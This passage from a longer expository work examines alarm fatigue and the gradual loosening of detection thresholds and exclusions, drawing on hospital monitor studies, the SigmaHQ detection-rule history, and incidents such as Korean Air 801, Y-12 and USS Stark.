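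A bedside monitor collects signals from electrodes on the patient's chest, a light sensor on a finger and sometimes a tube in an artery. Its software compares vital signs such as heart rate with upper and lower limits, and raises an alarm if a reading stays outside them for a few seconds. These limits are thresholds, like the one in a referral system. A separate program looks for abnormal rhythms in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The monitor also gives technical alarms, for example when an electrode comes loose.

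Some hospital alarms are false. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Many true alarms also need no response, such as when a child's heart rate briefly passes the limit during crying. Researchers call any alarm that needs no response nonactionable, whether it is true or false.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports how many alarms at a children's hospital were correct and how many called for action. In the intensive care unit, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% called for action. On a general ward, 39% were correct and 1% called for action. Of the ward's 266 heart-rate alarms, 87% were correct and none called for action.

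Perfect sensors would have removed only 13% of those heart-rate alarms. To remove the rest, the hospital would have had to change its rule about which heart rates set off an alarm. The benign triggers in network security pose the same problem.

### Counting alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, whose monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

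Four nurse scientists then checked whether 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm were true. They examined seven ECG leads, which are views of the heart from different combinations of electrodes, although the bedside screen showed only two. They also compared the ECG with other signals. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the pressure in an artery kept pulsing. Pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95%.

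The researchers judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false, so the positive predictive value was about 11%. One patient with a weak ECG signal produced 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

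Most of the true alarms were unimportant as well. Monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes, in six patients, lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

A true but unimportant alarm can also keep repeating. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. That patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

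Drew and colleagues did not time the nurses' responses, so their count measures the alarm burden but not its effect on attention. They also checked only episodes that set off an alarm, so their study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of alarms that were actionable varied between hospitals, from less than 1% to 36%, and was highest on adult wards.

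### Nurses on film

To find out whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses down, Bonafide and colleagues placed up to six small cameras in each patient's room. They recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and the other half were on a general ward. When they had recent alarm counts, the researchers first approached the nurses whose patients had the most alarms.

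The researchers measured response time only for alarms that could have signalled a threat to life and that began when no clinician was in the room. Response time ended when the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. For each of these alarms, they counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient over the preceding 120 minutes, updating the count every minute. They could therefore use an alarm only if they had two hours of video from before it, which left 647 alarms to analyse.

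| Setting | Nonactionable alarms in preceding 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Median response | Time taken to answer 75% of alarms | Response time estimated by statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
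| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The estimated response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest levels of exposure. The ward figures are odd, though, because nurses there answered half of the alarms at the highest exposure within 8.3 minutes, faster than at the lower levels, but left a quarter for almost an hour. There were only 58 alarms at that level, probably from a handful of patients, so one or two unusual afternoons could account for this.

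The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, so several explanations remain possible. A restless baby sets off many false alarms, and a nurse who has already checked on that baby five times has good reason to expect the sixth alarm to be false too. Slow responses might also cause the high counts, because a loose sensor can keep producing alarms until someone reattaches it. Bonafide and colleagues reasonably describe their result as consistent with alarm fatigue.

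The same team later filmed a larger sample and did adjust for other factors. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients in one inpatient unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. That is one alarm in 235, or about one actionable alarm for every eleven hours of video. The predictive value, about 0.4%, is even lower than the 1.5% in the 40-platform example.

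In this study, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Other circumstances had large effects.

| Circumstance | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal rhythm: 1.2 min | Any other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's workload | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Less than a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
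| Earlier alarms needing action | Yes: 5.5 min | No: 10.7 min |
| Patient in the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 min | No: 11.1 min |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |

The later study is stronger evidence on the effect of recent alarms because it was larger and accounted for workload and patient type. But it did not cover intensive care, where the earlier study found the clearest pattern.

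Fatigue could also build up over months instead of hours. In one study, experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, and responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) treated the study as evidence of this kind of fatigue. But people slow down late in a shift for many reasons, and experienced nurses may be better at recognising alarms that can wait.

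Paine and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2015 and found only two studies that compared alarm exposure with response time. One was the first video study. In the other, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. The number of *false* alarms made no difference. The slower response looks more like an effect of workload than of lost trust, since true and false alarms both take up time.

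### Choosing which alarms to ignore

Nurses in the larger video study responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, but took about ten minutes to respond to a typical alarm. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Bonafide's team suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem. The differences in the table fit this idea, since nurses responded faster to patients who had needed help before and more slowly when a parent was there to call them.

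The way researchers label alarms may exaggerate this skill. They count an alarm as actionable partly because someone acted on it, so a problem that passes before the nurse arrives can look unimportant in hindsight. Bonafide and colleagues reduced this bias in their first study by also counting alarms that staff should have acted on but missed or misread. An average based on so few actionable alarms can also hide one or two long delays.

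Observers at a large children's hospital shadowed nine nurses on a general ward, who explained their reasoning aloud as alarms sounded. During the sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers saw responses to 175, or 36%. The nurses mentioned noticing 45 alarms from outside a patient's room, and they went in for 15 of them. When they didn't go in, they usually said that the alarm had been brief, that a relative or colleague was with the patient, or that they had just checked the patient. Over the whole study, only 14 of 207 responses involved treatment such as giving more oxygen, and no patient had to move to intensive care during the observations.

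Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is often sensible. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited 30 seconds before responding would avoid most unnecessary trips, but would reach a baby in real trouble 30 seconds later.

The nurses' explanations cover only the alarms they mentioned, so nobody knows why the other 308 got no visible response. Some nurses said they could not hear one patient's monitor from inside another patient's room, so those 308 probably include alarms that nobody heard as well as some that nurses deliberately ignored.

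A low response rate is weak evidence of fatigue. A nurse who ignores 99 harmless alarms and runs to the one real one has a response rate of 1% and has made no mistakes. Fatigue would show up as slower or rarer responses to the alarms that matter, and researchers can measure that only if they know which alarms those were. Judging well which alarms to ignore also takes information, and an operator who receives a single image of an unfamiliar vehicle has far less of it than a nurse who knows the patient and can look into the room.

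### What fatigue questionnaires measure

Much of the recent research on alarm fatigue surveys nurses instead of timing their responses to alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. It counted 16 uses of questionnaires and six of observation or direct measurement, and some of those six measured the alarms themselves, such as how often they sounded. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so it shows what researchers have done but not how reliable the results are.

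Michels and colleagues propose a definition of alarm fatigue that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness, but these need not occur together. A nurse can find the noise exhausting and still answer every important alarm immediately, while another can feel calm because they have stopped paying attention to the alarms.

*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira, 2026) combined a survey with timed observation at a hospital in São Paulo. The researchers asked 92 nurses and nursing technicians whether frequent false alarms reduced attention or response, and about 85% of the nurses and 70% of the technicians said they did. But during 84 hours of observation, the average response time was 2.5 minutes, and only 3 of 49 alarms went unanswered for five minutes or more.

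Both results may be right. The observers recorded only one alarm every 105 minutes, partly because they watched one device at a time and left out alarms caused by routine care such as bathing. Staff may have been thinking of periods with far more alarms when they answered the questionnaire. The Army's gunner experiment found a similar gap between what people reported and what they did.

Researchers who time responses can still miss the important ones. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) reports average response times of about two to five seconds in two intensive care units, before and after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue. The analysis excluded every response longer than 20 seconds as an extreme outlier. The averages therefore reveal little about alarm fatigue, which would cause such long delays.

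Questionnaire scores are better suited to studying the strain on nurses. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites earlier research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (2026), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. Both scores are self-reported, however, and nurses who are already burnt out may find the same alarms harder to bear. In *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2025) surveyed 597 nurses at 12 hospitals in Inner Mongolia, a far larger sample than any of the video studies had. But their questionnaires cannot show whether nurses with high scores reach their patients later.

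### Deaths and injuries

The best-known figures on harm come from *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), published by the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals. It describes 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay.

The alert includes an example from a newspaper report. In 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury when his rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen set off alarms. Staff responded about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died several days later.

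The 98 "alarm-related" events cover much more than alarm fatigue. Hospitals cited alarms that someone had wrongly turned off in 36 events, a missing or inadequate alarm system in 30, alarms that staff could not hear everywhere in 25, and improper settings in 21. An event could have several causes. The Joint Commission also calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but gives no number.

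Investigators often have to infer alarm fatigue after the event. Drew and colleagues describe another death in 2010, after which nobody on the unit recalled hearing the patient's low heart-rate alarms. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but the staff may instead have been unable to hear the alarms.

Most hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that the reports cover only a small proportion of what happens. It advises against using them to judge how common the events are or whether they are increasing. Hospitals are probably more likely to report a death than a close call, so the figures do not mean that four in five alarm failures are fatal. The figures also leave out how many patients were on monitors and how many were saved by alarms, so they can't be used to calculate a risk.

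The alert also cites 566 alarm-related deaths recorded in a US Food and Drug Administration database between January 2005 and June 2010. Industry experts consider that an underestimate. The two collections cover overlapping years, so adding them together could count some patients twice.

Hospital research supports a link between alarm exposure and slower responses better than it supports any estimate of the resulting deaths, but even the link is uncertain. Two studies found slower responses to patients with many alarms, but the one that adjusted for the most other factors found no effect of recent nonactionable alarms. None of these studies measured whether heavier exposure led to more deaths. Video would be a slow way to find out. At the rate of the larger Philadelphia study, researchers would need about 11,000 hours of video to record 1,000 actionable alarms, and most of those patients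 would presumably survive however quickly the nurse responded.

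## How detection settings drift upward

Operators can ignore alarms, and organisations can stop them from sounding, as happened in many of the hospital events that the Joint Commission collected. A unit that runs a referral system can do much the same, usually through changes that look like routine maintenance. Over time, these changes tend to push detection settings upward, because the people who make them hear about false referrals all day but hardly ever hear about missed threats.

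### Five ways to send fewer referrals

The unit in the 40-platform example could reduce its false referrals in at least five ways.

| Change | Example | Threats that the system stops referring |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | Move the threshold from 2.33 to 2.5 | Those with borderline scores |
| Add an exclusion | Ignore vehicles under netting at a known friendly depot | Any hostile vehicle that parks there under a net |
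| Lengthen a delay | Refer an object only if its score stays high for ten seconds | Those that a sensor sees only briefly |
| Filter a class of object | Stop referring anything labelled "tractor" | Those that the model mistakes for tractors |
| Silence a channel | Turn off referrals from a drone with a dirty lens | Those that only this drone can see |

Only the first of these changes the number in the settings file. The others are often better engineering, because they remove a known source of false referrals without changing the rest of the system. But an exclusion or a filter leaves a fixed gap in detection, and an enemy who identifies the gap can use it every time. A delay has a similar weakness, because a drone may pass over a vehicle before the delay ends.

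Air-defence forces have used several of these methods. The crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had silenced a warning alarm before missiles hit the ship in 1987, and the North American air-defence command NORAD used to filter small, slow objects out of its radar picture.

The changes also add up, even if none of them looks serious on its own. Suppose a unit makes five in a year, and each removes 5% of the threats the system was still referring. The share of threats referred then falls from 75% to 58%.

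### Unequal feedback

In the example, a threshold of 2.33 produces about 1,600 false referrals in an eight-hour shift. Each one appears on a reviewer's screen and takes half a minute to check. Over the same shift, the system fails to refer about eight threats. If one in 20 of these is later discovered, two thirds of shifts will pass without anyone learning of a miss.

A missed threat may also cause harm days later and many kilometres away from the operator. Even when the harm is obvious, investigators may not trace it to an image that the system never referred. An enemy who has found a decoy that works has good reason to keep the unit from finding out.

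Raising the threshold, by contrast, brings a reward within the hour, because the queue gets shorter.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. Some participants read a description of the odds and payoffs. Others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing. Those who read the description tended to give rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled tended to give them too little.

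Small samples explain at least part of this. The participants typically drew about 15 outcomes, and a sample that size will miss a one-in-ten event about a fifth of the time. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people relied more heavily on the outcomes they had seen most recently. Fox and Hadar (2006) replied that sampling error could account for nearly all of the difference. If they are right, telling the people on watch in a referral system the true miss rate should correct most of the problem. That may not be enough if people also discount rare events they have seen for themselves.

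These choices involved small sums of money, so they are only indirect evidence about soldiers. But they suggest why a threshold might move away from its original value even if nobody is careless. The planners who first set it were probably working from a description that made a missed threat vivid and explicit, whereas the people who adjust it later are working from experience, which includes few misses.

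In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) describe a further problem with narrowing a rule for detecting computer intrusions. Analysts usually review a rule because it has produced an alert. An exclusion stops alerts for one circumstance, so it also removes the evidence that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. Meanwhile, the rule still produces other alerts and appears to be working normally. They say this explanation fits their data, but they did not measure the effect.

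### A simple model of drift

An illustrative model shows how far unequal feedback could move the threshold in the 40-platform example. The reaction rates are invented. Suppose that one false referral in every 100 prompts someone to raise the threshold by a small step. Whenever the unit discovers that the system failed to refer a threat, someone lowers the threshold by a step of the same size. The threshold stops drifting when the steps up and the steps down are equally frequent:

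(1/100) × 19,996 × [1 − Φ(t)] = q × 4 × Φ(t − 3)

Here t is the threshold, q is the share of misses that the unit discovers, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The left side is the number of steps up per hour, from 19,996 harmless inputs. The right side is the number of steps down per hour, from four threats whose average score is three standard deviations higher.

| Share of misses discovered | Threshold settles near | Threats not referred | False referrals an hour | Average time between discovered misses |
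|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.50 | 31% | 124 | 49 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 2.90 | 46% | 37 | 2.7 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 3.24 | about 60% | 12 | 8.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 3.62 | 73% | 3 | 34 hours |

A unit that discovers only one in 20 of its misses ends up missing nearly twice as many threats as a unit that discovers all of them. But it learns of a miss only a tenth as often, and it has a tenth as many false referrals, so anyone who judged the two units by their complaints and known failures would prefer the unit that misses more threats.

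The size of the steps affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles. If each step were a hundredth of a standard deviation and one miss in 20 were discovered, the threshold would climb from 2.33 to 3.1 in about nine days of continuous operation. By then the system would fail to refer 54% of threats, up from 25%, though no single step would have added more than 0.4 percentage points to that share.

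Where the threshold settles depends on how often people react to each kind of error. The harm done by a miss is not in the equation, although the rule for choosing the best threshold depends heavily on it. If only one false referral in 2,000 prompted a step up, a unit that discovered one miss in 20 would settle back at 2.5. Better feedback can also reduce misses as much as a better detector can. With a d′ of 4 and one miss in 20 discovered, the system would fail to refer 29% of threats, about the same as with a d′ of 3 and every miss discovered.

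Real units are unlikely to behave this neatly. People may complain less once the queue is short, which would stop the drift earlier, or they may get used to a short queue and want a shorter one. They probably also react more strongly to a discovered miss than to a false referral. If each discovered miss prompted 20 steps down, the average threshold would return to about 2.5 even if only one miss in 20 were discovered. The threshold would rise slowly between discoveries and drop sharply after each one. The model also leaves out threats that the system refers and the operator dismisses.

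### Nine years of exclusions

The best evidence on whether such changes accumulate comes from computer security. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed the history of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organisations use to search their computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion. For example, one rule flags when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, such as antivirus scans. Updates to the antivirus software kept triggering it, so a maintainer added an exclusion for tasks that the computer's own account had deleted or disabled.

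The collection is under version control, so every edit since December 2016 has a date and an author. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions that changed what a rule looks for, across 2,355 rules. They counted a revision as narrowing a rule if it increased the rule's exclusions but not its coverage.

Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended the period narrower than they began and 37 ended wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain the trend. Initial tuning of new rules does not fully explain it either, since the typical rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion.

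An estimated 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after a year and 86.7% after three years. Of the exclusions that maintainers did remove, 76% were removed within a year. An earlier study of the same rules found that when maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within about five days. That figure leaves out every change that nobody reversed, so it could make mistakes seem to be corrected faster than they are.

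Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers revisit an exclusion sooner when no other rule looks for the same kind of attack, even though such an exclusion matters more. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only coverage for an attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), but with only 71 exclusions in the smaller group, the test could have missed a modest difference.

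One rule, for example, raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that backup software uses, and that ransomware also uses just before it encrypts a victim's files. The rule has gained 27 exclusions, and 24 are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with slightly different versions. For the first 15 months, each exclusion named a specific program. Then, in October 2022, the maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders, with a comment asking users to replace this with the exact programs they run. That exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and everyone who downloads the rule gets it.

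Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that name a file or folder just by choosing the right file name. Another 33% would require prior access to a protected folder. In a military system, an attacker might similarly exploit an exclusion based on a paint scheme or a red cross on a roof by copying the marking.

The measurement seems sound. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the revisions that the software had counted as narrowing, leaving aside those that could not be judged. The method also misses some kinds of narrowing, such as replacing two specific exclusions with one broad one, so the true ratio is probably higher. Maintainers' notes support the link with false alarms. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the notes on narrowing revisions, compared with 3.0%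 of the notes on revisions that neither added nor withdrew exclusions.

The meaning of this result is less certain. A good exclusion should last, because harmless software usually stays harmless, so an old exclusion hasn't necessarily been neglected. The study can't identify which exclusions were mistakes, since that depends on the network where the rule runs. About 78% of the rules never gained an exclusion. SigmaHQ is also a public collection, and its maintainers respond to reports from many organisations rather than to the pressure a single team faces from its own alert queue.

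Applying this to military referrals is also an analogy, because these maintainers edited written conditions rather than a numeric threshold. Exclusions may last longer than threshold changes, since lowering a number is easy, while removing an exclusion requires finding out why someone added it and whether that reason still holds. However, a number can drift in smaller steps, and nobody has published a comparable history of thresholds in a deployed military system.

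### How organisations come to accept the change

Sociologists have described similar processes in careful organisations. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan examined why NASA kept flying the space shuttle after engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the engineers had more reason to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In a referral system, the equivalent of a safe return would be a week without apparent problems after someone raised the threshold, and nearly every week will be like that when threats are rare and most misses stay hidden.

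Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) analysed how two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook called the slow separation of local practice from written procedure practical drift. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which does little harm until another group expects the original rules to be followed. A headquarters could make this mistake by planning an operation around a referral rate that its drone unit had abandoned months earlier.

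Both books start with a disaster and trace its causes. Many organisations have presumably drifted in similar ways without an accident, and so were never written about. The concepts are therefore more useful for explaining how a loosened setting can come to seem normal than for predicting how often it leads to harm.

### Korean Air flight 801

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. Air traffic controllers there had a system designed to warn them when an aircraft was too low, but it raised no alert because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suppressed its warnings across almost all of the airspace it covered.

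The system originally covered a 55-nautical-mile radius. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that blocked alerts within 54 miles of the radar, leaving a ring one mile wide, or less than 4% of the original area. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the staff in Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure until they found a better way to handle nuisance alarms, but nobody documented the agreement.

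The change took effect in February 1995. An FAA evaluation that July listed it only as "informational", so nobody had to correct it. The next version of the software, in use from April 1996, kept the same settings. A second evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the problem. Guam is therefore an example of a single large change that persisted rather than many small ones.

The FAA adjusted the system's settings to reduce false alerts and restored it 17 days after the crash. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. When the FAA checked its other sites, it found a similar blocked area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about.

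NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) identifies crew errors as the probable cause. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not monitored it effectively. The suppressed warnings were a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's training.

The investigators' simulation showed that the original settings would have produced an alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was long enough to save the aircraft, but that judgement depends on what people would have done. The radar controller would have had to notice the alert and tell the tower, and the tower would have had to tell the crew. The controller was not watching the flight at the time and could have missed a visual warning that a separate system displayed six seconds before the crash. The suppressed system's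 alert would have come much earlier and made a sound, so it was more likely to get a response.

FAA representatives said the change was meant to reduce nuisance warnings, but the agency could not produce any records explaining the specific reasons for it.

### The silenced monitor at Massachusetts General

In January 2010, staff at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston found an 89-year-old man without a pulse, four days after abdominal surgery. He was on a heart monitor, but its alarm for lethal rhythms and the sound on the bedside unit were both off. The alarms had been working when he was admitted to the ward two days earlier. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives the hospital's own account of what went wrong.

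Investigators could not establish who had turned off the lethal-rhythm alarm, or when. No evidence shows that a nurse did it because they were tired of false alarms. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient's death brings focus to recurring problems with critical alarms* reported that the hospital's chief nurse suggested someone might have switched it off during another patient's emergency, thinking they had only paused it.

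The staff had reason to be confused, because the monitoring system was eight months old and they did not know that anyone could turn off its alarm for lethal rhythms. The screens displayed a message that the alarm was off, but the nurses did not understand what it meant.

The evidence for alarm fatigue concerns other, quieter alarms, which warned of low oxygen and a slow heartbeat. These did sound at the central station, the slow-heartbeat alarm for a prolonged period. HealthLeaders' *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that ten nurses could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on hallway signs over about 20 minutes. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, and Bryan and colleagues also list it among the causes. Both inferred this from the lack of a response. The hospital later installed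 more speakers and signs.

The hospital's engineers then checked more than 1,100 monitors and removed the option to turn off every rhythm alarm. The hospital also changed some less important default settings to reduce nuisance alarms. Whatever the reason for the silenced alarm, the case shows that one person can disable a safeguard that everyone else still relies on.

### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium and defaced its walls. The guard force knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but it did not promptly send anyone to look.

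According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), one guard silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port. Another broke the rules by searching with a movable camera, and did not notice the protesters in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

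Around the end of 2011, Y-12 had begun switching to a more sensitive alarm system but had kept the old sensors and wiring to save money. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% as a result, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Between May 2012 and July 2014, they made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled in an average month, and operators said they were repeatedly distracted. Nearly all of that period came after the break-in, so the guards on duty that night may have been used to a different share.

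Several officials and reviewers linked the false alarms to the guards' behaviour, with varying confidence. A senior security official told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that false alarms, together with overreliance on workarounds for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency". Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that House members heard that frequent false alarms from animals might have "numbed" the guards. A separate Department of Energy review counted high false alarm rates among the causes of the breach, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). It is well documented that a guard silenced an alarm without looking, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of how the guards' responses had changed, so the explanation is an inference.

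Safeguards at Y-12 weakened through broken equipment and unchecked alarms, not through an upward drift in the threshold, which the new system had lowered if anything. Still, the way managers handled the broken equipment closely resembles threshold drift. When a device failed, they could use a workaround, such as sending a guard to check the area in person, and one official said that cost could make such workarounds permanent. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never assessed how much the faults together had weakened security. Official reports continued to rate the site highly.

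At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing the following March, recorded in *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Diana DeGette said that the nuclear complex repeated the same cycle every few years: an incident led to an aggressive response, then time passed, people complained about the burden of oversight, and officials relaxed the rules until the next incident. She was talking about safety and security rules in general, but the drift model produces a similar cycle when a unit reacts strongly to the few misses it discovers.

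## What happened in air-defence units

Air-defence crews do much the same job as the operator of a referral system. When a sensor reports a possible attack, they have minutes to decide whether to believe it. False alarms preceded several well-known air-defence failures, but nobody measured how they had changed the crews' responses, and each crew had other serious problems on the day. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in Iraq believed false alarms, rather than dismissing real ones, and shot down two friendly aircraft.

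### USS *Stark*, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi Mirage fighter attacked it by mistake with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew.

The ship carried a receiver called the SLQ-32, which detects radar signals from aircraft and missiles and is designed to identify them. When it identifies a missile, it displays a symbol on a screen and can also sound an alarm. According to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had switched off the alarm's sound, and said afterwards that it went off too easily and interfered with analysing other signals. Neither operator saw a missile symbol on the screen.

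Turning the sound off may have made no difference, because the receiver may not have recognised the missiles. If the symbol never appeared, the alarm would presumably have stayed silent too. The crew said that the receiver detected the Mirage but did not identify the Exocets, according to *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. The Navy had put the receiver into production although tests in 1976 had found serious flaws, and later made more than 4,200 modifications to it. The description of the Exocet in the receiver's software may also have been wrong or out of date.

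A second system should have warned the crew. The ship's Phalanx gun has its own radar, and the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* quoted unnamed sources who said it should have sounded an alarm even with the gun in manual mode. The Navy later found that the gun was only on standby. The missiles also came in near the gun's blind zone, and nothing indicates that its radar detected them.

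The crew had earlier and clearer evidence of danger than either alarm could have given. The Navy's 1987 investigation (copy released by the U.S. Navy, 2018) reconstructs the last eleven minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:58 pm | The ship's radar detects the Mirage. |
| 9:03 | With the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to send it a standard warning. The officer in charge of the watch says to wait. |
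| 9:05 | At 32.5 nautical miles, the Mirage turns towards the ship. Nobody in the command centre notices. |
| 9:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile. A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew at first take for something on the surface. |
| 9:08 | The crew send two radio warnings. The Mirage fires its second missile. |
| 9:09 | The lookout calls out an incoming missile, but the message does not reach the officer in charge. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

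Nobody was at the weapons control console when the Mirage began its attack run. The technician responsible for the Phalanx had left for the toilet at about 8:50. The crew armed the launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar) only seconds before the first impact. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

The officer in charge assumed that the Mirage would fly past, as such aircraft always had. By the U.S. Naval Institute's count, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. These flights may have dulled the crew's response more than the SLQ-32 did, because each one looked like an attack but did American ships no harm. But this record was weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if all 330 flights had passed near an American ship, the true rate of attack on American ships could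 plausibly have been as high as one in 110.

Other crews had also seen repeated harmless flights but reacted differently. Three days before the attack on the *Stark*, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*. The *Coontz*'s crew asked the pilot to identify the aircraft, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. So a history of harmless flights can't fully explain what happened on the *Stark*.

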